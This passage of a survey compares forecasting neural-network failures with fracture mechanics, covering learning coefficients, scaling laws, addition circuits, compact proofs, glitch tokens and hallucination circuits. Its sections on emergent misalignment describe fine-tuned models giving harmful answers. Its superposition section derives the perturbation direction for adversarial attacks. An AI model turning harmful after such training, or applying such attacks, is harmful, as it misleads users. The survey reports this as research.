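apart from a logarithmic factor. Suppose that a network has two weights and that the loss rises with the square of any change in either. The settings then fill an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1, and a tolerance 100 times smaller leaves an area 100 times smaller. If one of the weights has no effect on the loss, λ is 0.5, and the area shrinks only tenfold. A low λ therefore means a simple solution that needs few precisely set weights.

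So λ might distinguish networks that have equal test scores but work by different rules. A network that has memorised its examples should use more of its weights than one that has found a general rule. In Watanabe's theory λ also helps to decide which rule a learner prefers. After n examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

n · L + λ · log n

where L is the loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a tiny network that has to store six features in two numbers. One solution arranges five of the features as a pentagon and has λ = 7 and L = 0.0687. Another arranges all six as a hexagon and has λ = 8.5 and L = 0.0482. By this formula, the simpler pentagon wins until about 450 examples, after which the hexagon's lower loss outweighs its complexity.

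That is a law of change with a switching point, but it applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Real training adjusts one network step by step. *Patterning* (2026) relies on the same Bayesian principle, and Hoogland and colleagues say that how this principle relates to ordinary training in general is not yet understood.

λ is also hard to measure in large networks. Researchers estimate it with a program that wanders randomly through the weights near the solution and records the average rise in loss. In a test described in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the estimate for the same trained model changed steadily with the setting that controls how far the program may wander, so two estimates are comparable only if their settings match. Nobody knows the true value for large language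 models, as Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They checked the estimates indirectly by compressing models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress, which supports λ as a measure of complexity but does not connect it with any failure.

The best evidence that λ tracks behaviour comes from a small language model, with about 3 million weights, studied by Hoogland and colleagues. They estimated λ throughout training and divided the run into five stages at the points where the curve levelled off. The model learned common word pairs in the first stage and longer phrases in the second. In the third and fourth it built the pair of attention heads that lets it continue an earlier pattern. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that they did not find out what mainly changed in the fifth.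 A λ curve can therefore show that something has changed without showing what. λ is also a single number for the whole network, whereas most failures concern particular inputs.

### Progress measures

The most precise internal signs of a coming change came from a network that researchers had already reverse-engineered. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. It first memorised its training examples and failed on other sums. After thousands more rounds of training, its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly, an effect known as *grokking*.

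Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm behind the network's correct answers, so they could separate its contribution to the output from everything else. They defined two *progress measures*: the loss when only the algorithm's part of the output remains, and the loss on the training examples when that part is removed. Both showed the algorithm forming gradually from about round 1,400 to round 9,400 of training, while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy on new sums jumped afterwards, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

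Using these measures requires knowing the network's algorithm first, and they mean nothing in a network that uses a different one. Nanda and colleagues also could not calculate in advance when the jump would come. Later researchers have looked for signs that don't depend on the task. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch found one in emergent misalignment, where the size of the correction that training applies to the weights peaked well before the model's behaviour changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similar internal signals, but they differed between phases of training and did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. Because the two groups' results differ, these signals are of little use to a developer as an early warning.

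### Scaling laws

Scaling laws come closest to the Paris law in form and reliability. They relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known one in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Doubling both lowers the loss to 1.89, which means that the typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 14.4 to 15.1 per cent.

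Every quantity in the formula is easy to measure, and researchers can use the law to make forecasts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But the constants are fitted to experimental results, and they change with the training data and the design of the network. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's results in 2024, they got an exponent of about 0.37 for the amount of data instead of 0.28.

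Loss is an average, so it does not show how a network will do on a particular task. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes a task that asks whether a bet was a wise decision, whatever its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, which nobody could have predicted from the smooth loss curve. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network may learn many separate skills, each quite suddenly and at its own scale, and that the sum of thousands of such jumps looks smooth. Faraday's law has a similar limit in corrosion, because it gives the total amount of metal lost but not where on the surface the loss occurs.

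### The missing critical value

Each of the other three requirements has at least one candidate that partly meets it. Scaling laws include a law of change, persona vectors are easy to measure for many traits, and loss means roughly the same thing for models that read the same text in the same way. But no one has found a critical value for any of the candidates in one model and then used it to predict failure in another.

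Experiments on emergent misalignment show how far researchers are from summing up a network's failures in a few quantities. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports when the effect appeared in 40-step fine-tuning runs on insecure code. The last safe point was step 8 in two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, but step 36 in a run of its base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. By the last safe point, the models had usually learned most of the task, 93 per cent on average, so a developer could often stop in time. But the developer would have to find that point by testing the model's behaviour during training, not from an internal measurement.

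A curve giving the probability of failure at each reading could replace a sharp critical value, as it does for specimens of the same metal that break after different numbers of cycles. Nadaf's results suggest such a curve for one model. When he added the "persona" directions to a model that had never had the bad training, harmful answers became steadily more common as he increased the strength of the addition, reaching 45.4 per cent. Removing the same directions throughout a bad fine-tuning run lowered harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, though it also stopped the model from learning the task. These results are among the strongest signs that a few internal directions can control a broad kind of failure. To serve as a failure model, the curve would have to hold for a second network, or at least change in a way that someone could calculate.

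### The dispute over the right level

Some researchers doubt that the search should start from internal mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare neural networks to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of weakly connected parts. They point out that meteorologists do not track molecules and psychologists do not add up neurons. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would have to leave out almost everything. They expect it to leave out the unusual cases in particular, which are often the dangerous ones.

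Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from a series of disappointing results that mechanistic work should get fewer resources. Saliency maps, which supposedly highlight the parts of an image that drove a decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different data set. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla did a single task, and the parts they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that removing whole layers often leaves most of a model's behaviour intact. They would rather study patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

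One reader who commented on the article questioned representation engineering because it assumes that concepts lie along fixed straight directions, whereas the geometry may shift with the context. Another described an experiment on a small language model trained on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features that the training had added, 13 had almost no effect when removed one at a time. Three of the five groups of features that were active together had effects two to seven times as large as the best single feature. The reader argued that mechanistic tools had found the kind of pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The results are the reader's own and unreviewed, but the point that the two approaches overlap is fair. Persona vectors, for example, are patterns across many neurons, and researchers test them by intervening inside the network.

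Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they expect a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They agree that networks are complex, but stress that the equation for each training step is known exactly and that anyone with access can record every weight and activation. As evidence that a theory is on its way, they cite simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve completely, and limits, such as infinite width, in which the mathematics becomes tractable. They also cite simple laws that fit real networks (including the scaling laws), progress in separating the effects of training settings (such as step size), and behaviour that recurs across very different models. They compare the new theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect that each would support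 the other.

Fracture mechanics gives some support to both sides. A wing contains far more detail than any language model, yet engineers can use a single number, K, because they only need to describe the conditions at the crack tip. The size of a system therefore does not by itself rule out a short description. But K was useful from the start because it described the place where the part breaks, whereas Simon and colleagues say their theory aims at accurate averages and coarse statistics and will not describe everything. A model that is right on average can still be wrong about the few inputs that cause harm, so the objection about unusual cases applies to their programme as much as to circuit tracing.

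## Small networks whose errors were derived from their algorithm

Researchers understand a few very small networks well enough to predict specific inputs that the networks will get wrong. They worked out the procedure each network uses and looked for inputs that the procedure can't handle, without finding a single number like K.

### How a network adds, and where it loses the carry

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two five-digit numbers. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a block of neurons that combines the heads' outputs. This network had one layer with three heads. It was trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it could not have memorised the answers.

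People add from the right, so each carry is ready when they need it. The network writes its answer from the left, as language models write text, starting with the highest digit. Quirke and Barez found that it computes each digit separately, in one step, from three neighbouring pairs of digits. One of three attention heads reads the pair in the digit's own place, and the other two read the next two pairs to the right. To check this, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average value. On sums without carries, doing this to the head that reads the digit's own pair raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing it to either of the others raised the loss only to 0.08.

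The procedure for a middle digit amounts to

digit = (s₀ + c₁ + n₁·c₂) mod 10

where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit of the result. Here s₀ is the sum of the digit's own pair, and c₁ is 1 if the next pair to the right sums to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The last term covers a carry from further away. A pair that sums to exactly 9 makes no carry of its own, but it passes on any carry that reaches it. So n₁ is 1 if the next pair sums to 9, and c₂ is 1 if the pair beyond it sums to 10 or more. If two pairs in a row sum to 9, the carry starts too far away for any of the three heads to read it.

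The sum 77778 + 22222 has four such pairs in a row. The correct answer is 100000.

| Place | Pair | Sum | Carry that the rule adds | Digit by the rule | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 7 + 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 7 + 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 7 + 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

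The rule therefore gives 099000. The prediction is most certain for the thousands digit, because the network computes the top two digits by a variant that Quirke and Barez did not fully work out. They report predicting the weakness from their analysis and then confirming it by experiment. The network handled sums like 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one pair, but had a high loss on sums like 445 + 555, where it passes through two. A second network, with a different random start and training method, had the same weakness.

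The rule also implies a failure rate. Two random digits sum to 9 with probability 0.1, and to 10 or more with probability 0.45. In a five-digit sum, a carry can start in three places and then meet two consecutive digit pairs that sum to 9, so the rule fails on 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35 per cent of random sums. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, rebuilt the one-layer network and tested it on a million questions, of which it got 12,621 wrong, or 1.26 per cent. If those questions had random digits, the predicted rate was within 7 per cent of the measured one, an accuracy few fatigue predictions match.

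The two papers differ on one detail. The later one gives 0901 as the network's answer to 555 + 446, whereas the rule gives 0001. A simpler rule without the last term would give 0901, but it would get about 17 per cent of random sums wrong, so the measured error rate fits the fuller rule much better.

A random test of 10,000 sums would include about 135 that the rule gets wrong, so testers would notice the mistakes but might not learn their cause. Random testing would work much less well on a network that could pass a carry through three pairs but not four. With random digits, a carry followed by four pairs that sum to 9 occurs about 4.5 times in 100,000 sums, so the network would get a perfect score on nearly two in three tests of 10,000 sums. Anyone who knew the network's rule could write down a failing sum at once.

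### Networks that pass the carry on

Training the one-layer network on more examples with long carries made it learn faster but no more accurate. Adding a fourth or fifth head did not help either, but adding a second layer did. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks in total, nearly all with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both with numbers of 5 to 15 digits.

The accurate networks add by a different procedure. As the digits arrive, the network sorts each pair into one of three classes: certain to produce a carry (1), certain not to (0), or uncertain because it sums to 9 (U). An uncertain pair then takes the value of the pair to its right. For 77778 + 22222 the classes are U, U, U, U and 1. The units pair is never uncertain, because nothing to its right can send it a carry, so here its 1 passes to all the others. By the equals sign the network has every carry it needs, so it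 can write the first digit correctly. Quirke and colleagues also wrote this procedure as an ordinary program, which added a million pairs of numbers without an error.

Each network answered a million test questions, and 29 of the 46 got fewer than 10 wrong. Several got none wrong, but their true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7 per million at 95 per cent confidence. Random questions also almost never test the longest carries. In a 13-digit sum, a carry from the units passes through all twelve other pairs of digits less than once in a trillion sums. Confidence in such cases has to come from targeted examples and from knowing the network's procedure.

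Quirke and colleagues therefore checked that the networks use the algorithm. An automated search found the same set of steps in all 27 accurate networks that do addition. In four of these networks, they replaced the internal value of a single deciding carry with the value from another sum, and exactly the affected answer digits changed. In a five-digit network, they also kept only the 48 of 152 components on their map and replaced the rest with average values. The network retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, while keeping a random set of 48 components retained none. With a harsher replacement method, the mapped components retained 62 per cent. The map explains how the network adds, but the missing 6 per cent is thousands of times larger than the failure rate they were trying to certify, so the map alone does not show that the network errs only a few times in a million.

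The map also missed components that duplicate one another's work, because removing any one of them changes little. For six-digit subtraction, the mapped components alone kept half of the accuracy or less, and restoring about ten duplicated heads brought it back to 94 per cent or more. Training can also introduce faults that can't be seen from a network's design. Two six-digit subtraction networks with the same structure and amount of training, but different random starts, got 2 and 3,889 questions in a million wrong. Each trained network therefore has to be examined, even if another of the same design subtracts reliably.

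### Modular addition as rotation

The network in the grokking experiment adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 113. Nanda and colleagues found that it does this by turning addition into rotation around a circle. Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with 12 in place of 113. Nine hours is a turn of 270 degrees and five hours is 150, so together they turn the hand 420 degrees, which leaves it at 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

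The network stores each number a as the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w sets the size of one step. It combines two numbers with a school formula:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. If 113 numbers are evenly spaced in order on a single circle, the neighbours of the correct answer score 0.998, so a slight disturbance could give one of them the highest score. The network avoids this by adding up scores from several circles on which the numbers lie in different orders. For example, if consecutive numbers are 14 steps apart on a second circle, the same two wrong answers score only 0.71 there.

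The procedure is correct for every pair of numbers, so any errors come from imprecise execution or from leftover memorised answers, which the progress measures track. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) calculates a limit on the imprecision directly from the weights. It shows that the block of neurons approximates the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle the rectangle's height can be off by at most 2d. Adding up these errors gives a limit on the total error for every input, without running the network on any of them. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

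This task has only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a computer could try them all. The calculation is interesting because it would still be possible for tasks with too many inputs to try.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how much an explanation of how a network works helps to shorten a proof of its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the 151 networks. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy with far less computation.

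The networks copy whichever number gets the most attention, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. So if a sequence contains three 40s and one 41, the 41 gets only 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 per cent, of the attention, which makes such sequences hard. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7. Little more than one in 10,000 sequences consist entirely of such small numbers, so they could explain less than a fifth of the average network's errors.

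The explanation shortens the proof because it shows which sequences need separate checks. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this type answers correctly on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it also answers correctly on the sequences that mix them. This reduces the number of cases to check from the order of 64⁴ to 64³. Shorter proofs group the cases further and assume the worst case within each group. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to a power of two.

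| Proof | Operations | Minimum accuracy proved | Errors allowed per 1,000 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 0.8 |
| Check simple sequences (cubic) | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 47 |
| Group cases as well (sub-cubic) | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 298 |
| Simplify the matrices too (quadratic) | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 717 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, but it allows nearly 60 times as many errors as the networks actually make. It overestimates failures, as a conservative crack calculation does. The quadratic proof guarantees an accuracy that is still better than random guessing, which would be right about 1.6 per cent of the time, but too low for a user to rely on.

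The main obstacle to a useful proof is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues could describe the main attention calculation almost completely with one pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. But several matrices go into that calculation, and simplifying each leaves a small remainder. Nobody has a short explanation of why the remainders mostly cancel, so a proof has to allow for them all reinforcing one another. If 100 independent errors can each be +1 or −1, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but a worst-case proof must allow for 100. In the real networks, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting proof showed nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest arguing about typical cases instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

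Progress on larger networks has been limited, partly because each network needed a proof written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically using a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activations of many layers at once as a sum of features from one learned dictionary. The paper tests the method on a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The proven limit on the error was meaningful for a single block of neurons but not for the whole model, because each layer can magnify the error it receives. If every layer tripled the incoming error and added 0.1 of its own, the total would be 0.1 after one layer and 4.0 after four.

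Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, could work with GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose small version has 124 million weights, because they tried to prove much less. They certify that an attention head still gives most weight to the same word after small changes to the numbers that represent the input. Earlier researchers had classed two heads in the first layer as doing the same job, spotting a repeated name, but the two differed greatly in stability. On 60 test sentences, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head every time and the other only once.

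These changes are much smaller than replacing a word. Even the larger ones Zhang and colleagues tested were only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other word. In deeper layers, the guarantee also depends on sampled estimates, which they multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The safety factor is sensible engineering, but the guarantee is no longer strictly a proof. None of these certificates limits how often GPT-2 gives a wrong answer.

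### Interference between features

Many image classifiers change their answer after an alteration too small for a person to see. Interpretability researchers have a possible mechanism for these *adversarial examples*. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. In a space of 20 dimensions, at most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network that stores 100 features there has to let some of them overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then a reading of feature j gives

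aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

summed over all the other features. The sum is interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But suppose that 30 unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by only 0.1 changes the reading by 0.3.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed, though it leaves open how much of the problem superposition explains in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work to networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition through the training data, since a network packs features more tightly when few of them occur together. Vulnerability generally rose with the number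 of features per dimension, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition.

That makes features per dimension look like a damage parameter, though an incomplete one. Vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs, and networks trained against attacks were often more robust than others with the same amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps between features matters as well as the total.

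Gorton and Lewis had no direct way to measure superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reproduced activations more accurately in versions of the network that resist attacks, as expected if those versions have less superposition. In the last layer, strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary features as ordinary images did. They could not think of another cause for the better reproduction, but they acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to see the effect, so they cannot say how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

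Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the attacks themselves. Their small linear network compresses its input through a matrix W and then scores each class c by how far the compressed input points along a direction w_c. If the correct class is j, the most effective small change to the input that favours a wrong class k is proportional to

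Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Everything in this expression comes from the weights. It also gives the point of failure, since the answer flips to k when the size of the change exceeds the gap between the two scores divided by the length of this vector. Stevinson and colleagues then let a standard attack program search for harmful changes by trial. The changes it found pointed in almost the same direction as the formula's, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes gave 0.

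For a linear network, that agreement is almost mathematically guaranteed, with or without superposition, because the attack program follows the same gradient that the formula describes. Evidence from attacks that work on several networks is more informative. An attack designed for one network succeeded on another only 5 per cent of the time when their features were arranged differently, and 98 per cent when the arrangements matched. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found that successful attacks had the structure their theory predicts, often after they had inserted a narrow layer to force superposition. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that there are other causes.

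### What these cases require

All of these predictions require a known task. Quirke and colleagues could look for errors in long carries because those are the hard part of addition. The proofs by Gross and colleagues need a rule that scores every output and a probability for every input, both of which are easy to write down for finding the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a rule that scores how helpful a language model's reply is, or a probability for everything people will type. Stevinson and colleagues could read their feature directions straight from the last layer, where each direction belongs to a labelled class, but the features inside a language model come without labels.

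All these researchers also had full access to the weights and activations, as the developers of large models do. Size is a harder obstacle than access. Gross and colleagues tried sequences of several lengths, but they could feasibly run a network on every possible sequence only up to a length of four numbers. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it has over 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences.

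The addition networks have about 10 million weights and a vocabulary of 14 symbols, and each learned only arithmetic. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) independently found that small networks split addition in a similar way, with digit sums in the first layer and carries in the second, and found suggestive signs of the same split in three language models with 7 billion weights. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to the largest language models, which seem to add by a mixture of other methods.

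## Failures of language models predicted from their circuits

Quirke and Barez worked out which sums their small network would get wrong, then ran those sums and saw it fail. Researchers who study large language models usually start with a wrong answer and trace the computation that led to it, looking for a cause. This can be valuable, as when May and Woods traced memory errors to radioactive packaging. But once people know what went wrong, they can find a plausible cause for almost any error. The cause supports a prediction only if it also shows which other inputs the model will get wrong.

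Researchers also use "prediction" to mean two different things. Some identify the failing inputs from the weights before the network has processed any of them, which is like calculating a part's life from its drawing. Others run the network on an input and judge from its activations whether the answer is right, without knowing the right answer. This is more like monitoring a gear while it runs, and it gives no warning until the input has arrived.

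### Three standards for an explanation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three standards that an explanation of a network should meet before anyone relies on it to find faults:

- It is *falsifiable* if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong.
- It is *reproducible* if the method finds the same mechanism on every run, and still finds it after small disturbances.
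- It is *predictive* if it implies what the network will do under stated conditions that nobody has tried yet.

They illustrate the need for prediction with a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender. Suppose every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the masculine form could then be detecting doctors or detecting men, and both readings fit all the training text. The two readings lead to different predictions for a sentence with a female doctor, so a researcher has to try such a sentence to find out which is right.

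Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods against these standards: sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention maps and probes. Concept bottleneck models are networks that must pass their reasoning through concepts chosen by experts. Attention maps show how much weight a network gives to each word, and probes are simple classifiers trained to read some property from the activations.

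| Family of methods | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

No family meets all three standards, and none gets a definite yes for prediction. The ratings come from a position paper, so they are reasoned judgements, not measurements. Sparse autoencoders, for example, do badly on reproducibility because the features they find depend on their training data, and because changing a feature may alter the network's behaviour on one input but not on a similar one. The ratings describe whole families, and individual studies can do better or worse.

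### Tokens that training missed

The clearest prediction from weights alone concerns single tokens. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, builds this vocabulary beforehand, often from different text, so some tokens hardly ever occur in the model's training text. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not correctly repeat certain tokens, now called *glitch tokens*. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username.

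Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, worked out what such neglect should do to the weights. Each token has its own row of weights, which the model looks up whenever the token appears in the input. Training corrects that row only when the token appears. Many training programs also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so the row of a token that never appears shrinks towards zero. If decay removes a fraction d at each step, the length of the row after n steps is

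L = L₀ · (1 − d)ⁿ

where L₀ is the starting length. With d at one hundred-thousandth and 500,000 steps, only 0.7 per cent of the length is left. A very short row therefore suggests that the model has hardly seen the token.

Some models use the same embedding rows to read tokens and to choose the next one. Every row then changes at every training step, because training lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next. The rows of tokens that never come next all move in much the same direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo therefore measured how closely each row's direction matched that of the rows for tokens they knew to be unused.

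They ranked the vocabulary in this way and took the most suspicious 2 per cent. They then tested each of these tokens with prompts that lead the model to repeat an ordinary token with high probability, and counted a token as a confirmed failure if its probability stayed below 1 per cent on all the prompts. For one open model, OLMo 7B, they also tested the rest of the vocabulary. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of these were among the 993 the ranking had picked. A random choice of 993 tokens would have caught about four.

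The prediction came before the test, and the test also counted failures that the prediction missed. The mechanism also fits the differences between models that share a vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same text collection as its tokenizer, and only 10 of its suspicious tokens failed. OLMo has nearly the same vocabulary but different training text, and had more than 17 times as many failures. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary, had 200 confirmed failures, while the largest GPT-2 had 67.

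The length of a row is much like a damage parameter, and weight decay gives a law for how it changes. The critical value is less satisfactory, because the ranking has no natural cut-off and Land and Bartolo chose 2 per cent as a compromise between effort and coverage. Their method also doesn't show what the model will output when given such a token, and it covers only a small share of a language model's errors.

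Later methods mostly look for the same tokens in other ways. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two of them. GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters among the rows, and its developers tried it on seven models and 182,517 tokens. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next, so it doesn't depend on a known pattern in the rows. GlitchProber uses attention patterns and activity in the middle layers, according to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025). GlitchMiner and GlitchProber have to run the model, so they lose the advantage of predicting from the weights alone. The latest work, *GlitchPatch* (2026), describes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

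### Invented facts and wrong articles

Language models more often fail by inventing facts. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a mechanism for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used *transcoders*, which approximate a block of neurons with a few features from a learned dictionary, to draw *attribution graphs*. These graphs show how strongly each feature raises or lowers others on the way to a particular output, but they leave out part of the computation.

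In the graphs, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. If a question contains a name the model recognises, "known entity" features suppress them and the model answers. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

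The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Recognizing his name had suppressed its default of declining to answer. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues had reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models, and could use them to make the models invent facts about unknown names or decline to answer about known ones.

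The interventions support this account, but it explains errors the researchers already knew about. It does predict that invented facts should be most common for names a model has met often enough to recognise but not often enough to learn much about. Testing this would require choosing many such names, measuring the known-entity signal before the model answers, and then counting the invented facts. The Anthropic researchers worked through individual examples, which can show that a mechanism exists but not how many of a model's invented facts it causes.

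*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses similar methods to explain a smaller mistake. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models tested, the one with 14 billion weights got more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed "an" right, while those with 1.7 billion or fewer always wrote "a". In the large model, features for "accountant" were already active before it wrote the article. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights had far fewer such features active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an".

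Multiplying the activation of these planning features by five made "an" much more likely, while doing the same to randomly chosen features did not help. A researcher could count the active planning features before the model writes the article to forecast whether it will choose the right one. Hanna and Ameisen used this count to compare known successes with known failures, so its accuracy as a forecast is still unknown.

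### Arithmetic by partial rules

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of training on text, and their methods seem less tidy than those of the networks Quirke trained. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3, and found that a small set of neurons accounts for most of the models' accuracy. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule, such as raising the score of all answers in a certain range or of all multiples of some number. No single rule determines the answer, but together they usually give the correct answer the highest score.

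An invented example shows how such a system could fail. Suppose that for 93 + 64 one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 169, and another adds a point to every answer that ends in 7. The answers 157 and 167 then have two points each. If a third neuron adds a point to every answer from 140 to 159, the model correctly outputs 157. If no neuron covers that range, it may equally well output 167. A complete list of the rules would show where such gaps are, and so which sums the model is likely to get wrong.

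Nikankin and colleagues tested part of this idea by removing neurons whose rules applied to particular sums. Accuracy fell more on those sums than on others. The researchers made this prediction before seeing the result, but it concerned errors they had caused by damaging the model. Predicting the undamaged model's errors would require knowing where its rules have gaps.

The Anthropic study found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out that it ends in 5, and only 95 fits both. This implies that if the estimate is too far off, the answer should still end in 5 but be wrong by ten. Counting the model's wrong answers by the size of the error would test this. When asked how it does such sums, the model described carrying digits, the method children learn at school, so its own explanation can't serve as a test.

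*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a different explanation, in which GPT-J and two similar models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotation, much as Nanda's small network did. The two published explanations of GPT-J's addition may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to one stretch of a helix could appear to follow a rule about a range of numbers. But a researcher who wanted to predict GPT-J's errors would have to choose which explanation to use.

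### Correctness on unfamiliar inputs

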